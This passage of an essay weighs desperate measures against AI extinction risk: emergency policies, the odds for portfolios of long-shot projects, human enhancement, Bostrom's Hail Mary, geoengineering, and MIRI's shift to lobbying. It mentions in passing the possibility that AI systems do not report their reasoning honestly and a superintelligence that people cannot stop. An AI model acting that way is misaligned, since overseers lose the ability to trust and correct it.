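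Several governments have begun to prepare for AI emergencies. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) reports that in February 2025 China's national emergency plan listed AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Chinese law divides the response to an emergency into prevention, early warning, rescue and recovery. A voluntary framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory adds "yellow lines", at which developers should take more precautions, and "red lines", at which they may have to stop development. California requires developers to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

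So far, most of this is assessment and paperwork. Zhang and colleagues note that China's rules are aimed mainly at harmful content and ordinary security problems, not catastrophes. They want measures that prevent a disaster, as fire-resistant building codes do, rather than ones that help people escape it. That is the right priority for a danger that could kill everyone, because there may be nobody left to rescue.

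Preparation also lets people take advantage of good luck. In the earlier example, a last-minute vaccine saves people only if factories can make it. A government that has kept spare factories running can use a vaccine it neither expected nor invented.

### Many small long shots

A government that doesn't know what will work can try many things at once. If it funds twenty independent projects, each with a 1 percent chance of saving humanity, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18 percent. But if each project also has a 0.5 percent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or 9.5 percent.

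Suppose a disaster from any one project kills everyone, even if another project succeeds. Suppose also that humanity keeps its baseline chance of survival if none of the twenty projects has any effect. The table compares these projects with one large gamble that has the same 18 percent chance of success but kills everyone if it fails.

| Baseline chance of survival | Twenty harmless projects | Twenty projects that could each cause disaster | One large gamble |
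|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19.0% | 17.3% | 18.2% |
| 20% | 34.6% | 31.3% | 18.2% |
| 50% | 59.1% | 53.5% | 18.2% |
| 80% | 83.6% | 75.7% | 18.2% |

At a baseline of 1 percent, the three options look almost equally good, but they differ more if the actor has underestimated humanity's chances. The harmless projects help at every baseline, while the dangerous ones do harm above about 63 percent and the large gamble does harm above 18 percent. If a disaster meant lasting misery twice as bad as survival is good, the dangerous projects would be worse than certain extinction at a baseline of 1 percent, though not at the higher baselines in the table.

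In a short post, simon, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum who draws on ideas from trading, reaches a similar conclusion about charity. When the possible loss is small and the possible gain is very large, donors should welcome variance and spread their money, since they need only a few winners. This makes it easier to support a health programme that might not work but is unlikely to hurt anyone than to support AI safety research, which might lead to more dangerous AI, or lobbying, which could backfire.

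An action with a large downside can look harmless at first. Yudkowsky introduced Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two founders of DeepMind, to the investor Peter Thiel, who became their first major backer. Transformer's *Book Review* of Yudkowsky and Soares says that Thiel's money helped start the AI race Yudkowsky had spent years warning against. Hardly anyone would have thought to assess the risks of an introduction beforehand. Others might have funded DeepMind anyway.

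The 18 percent figure also requires the projects to fail independently. Suppose all twenty would work only if AI systems report their reasoning honestly, which has a 5 percent chance of being true, and that each project then has a 20 percent chance of success. Each still has a 1 percent chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 4.9 percent. A funder should therefore favor projects that rely on different assumptions, even if some seem slightly less promising. Shared causes have the opposite effect for disasters, because they make several more likely to happen together and so make it less likely that any happens at all.

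Some projects only work above a certain size. Researchers may learn nothing from a vaccine trial with a twentieth of the patients it needs, so a government might do better to pay for three full-size trials than twenty that are too small. The 1 percent estimates may also be too high, since funders tend to pick projects they have overestimated.

### Questions for any proposal

Someone who wants others to support a desperate measure should be able to answer five questions:

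1. By what steps would it work, and which of them has anyone tested?
2. What does it do if the estimate of doom is wrong?
3. Can people stop it, and can they undo what it has already done?
4. Who else bears the risk, and have they agreed to it?
5. Does it use up trust or time that other plans need?

Estimating a desperate plan's chance of success is often enough to rule it out. A plan that needs five steps to work, each with an even chance, succeeds about 3 percent of the time, and many desperate plans include a step that nobody can describe. Todd looks for actions that help, or are at least roughly neutral, according to many views of the danger. He warns that any of them could still make things worse, and that anyone confident of helping is wrong.

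One serious drawback needn't rule a proposal out. An amputation can't be undone, but surgeons understand the procedure and the patient consents to it. A proposal that can't be stopped, endangers everyone and has no tested steps has nothing comparable in its favour.

#### Enhancing human intelligence

Yudkowsky and Soares both think people at their present level of ability shouldn't be trying to align a superintelligence. They would rather humanity made some people much smarter and let them work on it. One method is to choose or alter the genes of future children, as the August 2026 essay on that subject proposed. Another is uploading, which means scanning a brain in enough detail to run it as a computer program.

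The steps are clearest for genetics. Clinics can already test embryos and choose among them, though the expected gain in intelligence is small. Larger gains would require editing many genes safely, which nobody has done in people, and the children would then need about twenty years to grow up. Uploading is probably decades away, since no scanner can record a whole human brain in the necessary detail. Either way, the plan can help only if AI development is delayed for a long time.

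If the estimate of doom is wrong, editing embryos still gives the world some very able people, who might cure diseases or might build dangerous technology sooner. Doctors can stop editing embryos, but they can't reverse an edit in a living person, who may pass it on. The children bear the medical risk and can't consent to it. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first babies with edited genes, and a court later sent him to prison. A campaign against AI that became known for a similar experiment would lose many allies.

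Uploads could themselves be dangerous. One critic pointed out that even a very kind person, made superintelligent and left running for millions of subjective years, might destroy everyone else through a careless physics experiment. A defender suggested uploading many people and improving them slowly, so that none became much more powerful than the rest. Research on safer ways to choose embryos and scan brains could be part of a portfolio, but enhancement is a poor emergency measure.

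#### A Hail Mary for AI values

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described a last resort for engineers who can't work out how to give an AI human values, and called it a Hail Mary. In a very large universe, other civilisations may have built superintelligences and aligned them, and some of those civilisations may have values that overlap with ours. The engineers could therefore tell their AI to do what it thinks those distant superintelligences would want. The AI would need to make good guesses about them but wouldn't need to contact them, and its guesses would improve as it became more intelligent.

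The proposal is attractive because "superintelligence" might be easier to define for a machine than "a good life". But nobody has tested any of the steps. The engineers would need a definition that picked out the right minds, a way to make the AI care about what those minds wanted, and a reason to expect that they would want humans to flourish. Distant civilisations might be indifferent or hostile to humans, or have values close enough to ours to produce the near misses that Tomasik fears.

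People could probably not stop a superintelligence once it was acting on such a goal, and everyone would bear the risk without having agreed to it. Launching it makes no sense for anyone who could wait. Studying the idea is different, because a philosopher can write a paper about it and later abandon it.

Even a fallback that would help in an emergency can do harm by making the emergency more likely. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a company launches an unsafe AI. Humanity's chance of survival is 1 percent if the company launches and 80 percent if it holds back, which makes 40.5 percent overall. A fallback raises the chance of survival after a launch to 5 percent, but it also makes the company bolder, raising the chance of a launch to 55 percent. The overall chance of survival then falls to 38.8 percent.

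#### Cooling the climate in an emergency

If global warming suddenly became much worse, governments could send aircraft to spray sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, where it forms tiny particles that reflect sunlight. The first steps of this proposal are much better understood than those of the other two. In 1991 the eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines put millions of tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere and cooled the world by about half a degree Celsius for a year or two. The particles don't remove carbon dioxide, so the oceans would keep becoming more acidic.

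If governments sprayed reflective particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet, and warming turned out to be milder than they feared, they would have risked damaging the ozone layer and changing rainfall for little benefit. In the first few years they could stop, and the particles would fall out of the air within a year or two. Stopping gets more dangerous the longer the programme lasts. If the particles had been offsetting 2 degrees of warming for fifty years and a war grounded the aircraft, most of that warming would return within a decade or two, far faster than farmers and wildlife could adapt.

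A single rich state could afford a programme to cool the planet by releasing sulphur dioxide from aircraft, so the unilateralist's curse applies. Farmers who depend on the monsoon would share the risk, whichever country sent the aircraft. In 2022 a small American company, Make Sunsets, released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide in Mexico without asking permission, and the Mexican government then announced a ban on such experiments. As with other fallbacks, governments that expect cooling to work may also do less to prevent the problem, in this case by cutting emissions more slowly.

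These answers support preparing rather than acting. Governments could study the particles on a small scale and agree on who would decide whether to use them, how long they would be used and who would bear what burdens. In an emergency, cooling might then give governments time to cut emissions. Without those cuts, each year of cooling would make stopping more dangerous.

### What MIRI chose

MIRI has faced this kind of choice itself. Yudkowsky and two colleagues founded it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and by about 2003 MIRI was working on alignment. It began an ambitious new research effort in 2017, but in December 2020 Soares wrote that the effort had "largely failed". MIRI spent part of the next two years looking for a better plan.

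In 2023 MIRI began to put policy and public argument ahead of technical research. Stewart (2024), in *April 2024 Newsletter*, explains that MIRI had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time, but relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to stop frontier AI development for a very long time. Malo Bourgon, who had run MIRI's operations, replaced Soares as chief executive, and Soares became president.

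The new hope came from the public reaction to ChatGPT and to MIRI's own warnings. At a US Senate forum in 2023, Senator Chuck Schumer opened by asking the guests for their probability of doomsday, while other senators took notes. MIRI still thought policy was very unlikely to save humanity, but more likely to than any other plan it knew of. Choosing the most promising option is sound even when none looks good, and in this case it led to lobbying rather than a wild gamble.

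MIRI's head of research disagreed and wanted to keep a substantial focus on technical work, especially work that regulators and the companies' decision-makers could use. An outside critic predicted that MIRI would achieve little in politics and would discourage people from doing research.

One employee says MIRI tries many unusual things that each have a small chance of working, which produces a lot of failures and "the occasional home run". He counts the 2025 book as a great success. A prospective donor asked how MIRI knew which projects had succeeded and what they implied about future ones. The employee had little to offer in reply, because MIRI keeps trying things it hasn't done before. This is a weakness in funding many unlikely projects, since nobody can move money towards what works without measuring it.

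MIRI's current work reflects the change. It spent about $7 million in 2025, and its communications team has grown from five people to thirteen, according to *MIRI Newsletter 125*. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) lists a sample treaty for halting frontier AI development, six technical papers on how to govern AI, and a daily news service. The news service also covers jobs and privacy, in the hope that readers who come for those subjects will become interested in the risk of extinction.

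Yudkowsky and colleagues recall that Representative Brad Sherman held up the book in Congress in January 2026. Yudkowsky and Soares briefed Senator Bernie Sanders, who in April hosted a public forum on AI as a threat to humanity's existence. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that by September, legislators in both the United States and Britain had introduced bills to ban superintelligent AI. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar sponsored the American bill. According to Resistbot's petition *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would create a new cabinet-level agency and pause advanced AI development until safety standards exist.

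It is hard to say how much of this MIRI caused. The Hugging Face hack, Coxon's resignation and the companies' own warnings would have alarmed politicians anyway. In June Anthropic endorsed having a way to slow or temporarily halt frontier AI development, and MIRI reported this in its news without claiming credit. MIRI's years of argument may have mattered mostly because they gave alarmed people a proposal to consider, which is the purpose of preparing for an opening.

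MIRI's attempts to persuade the public have had mixed reviews. Alexander's *Book Review* says MIRI believes the public is tired of carefully tested messages and might rise up against AI if someone made the case plainly. But Collier's *More Was Possible* finds the book less coherent than its authors' earlier writing, with examples that don't quite make sense. In November MIRI launched an advertising campaign with a video it planned to show in cinemas. *rcc's Shortform* (2026) complains that the video never defines superintelligence or explains why it would kill anyone, so it persuades viewers only that extinction would be bad.

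Others object to the policy itself. Weiss-Blatt (2026), in *The Power Grab of the AI Doomers*, calls such politics authoritarian and says it has turned thought experiments into proposals for mass surveillance of researchers. A worldwide ban would certainly require inspections, and people who think the danger is small would lose money, privacy and benefits from AI. But they can argue against the ban in public, vote against it and repeal it later if it proves unnecessary.

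By autumn MIRI was telling supporters that the global conversation about AI had begun. There is still no treaty, and AI companies are still building more capable systems.
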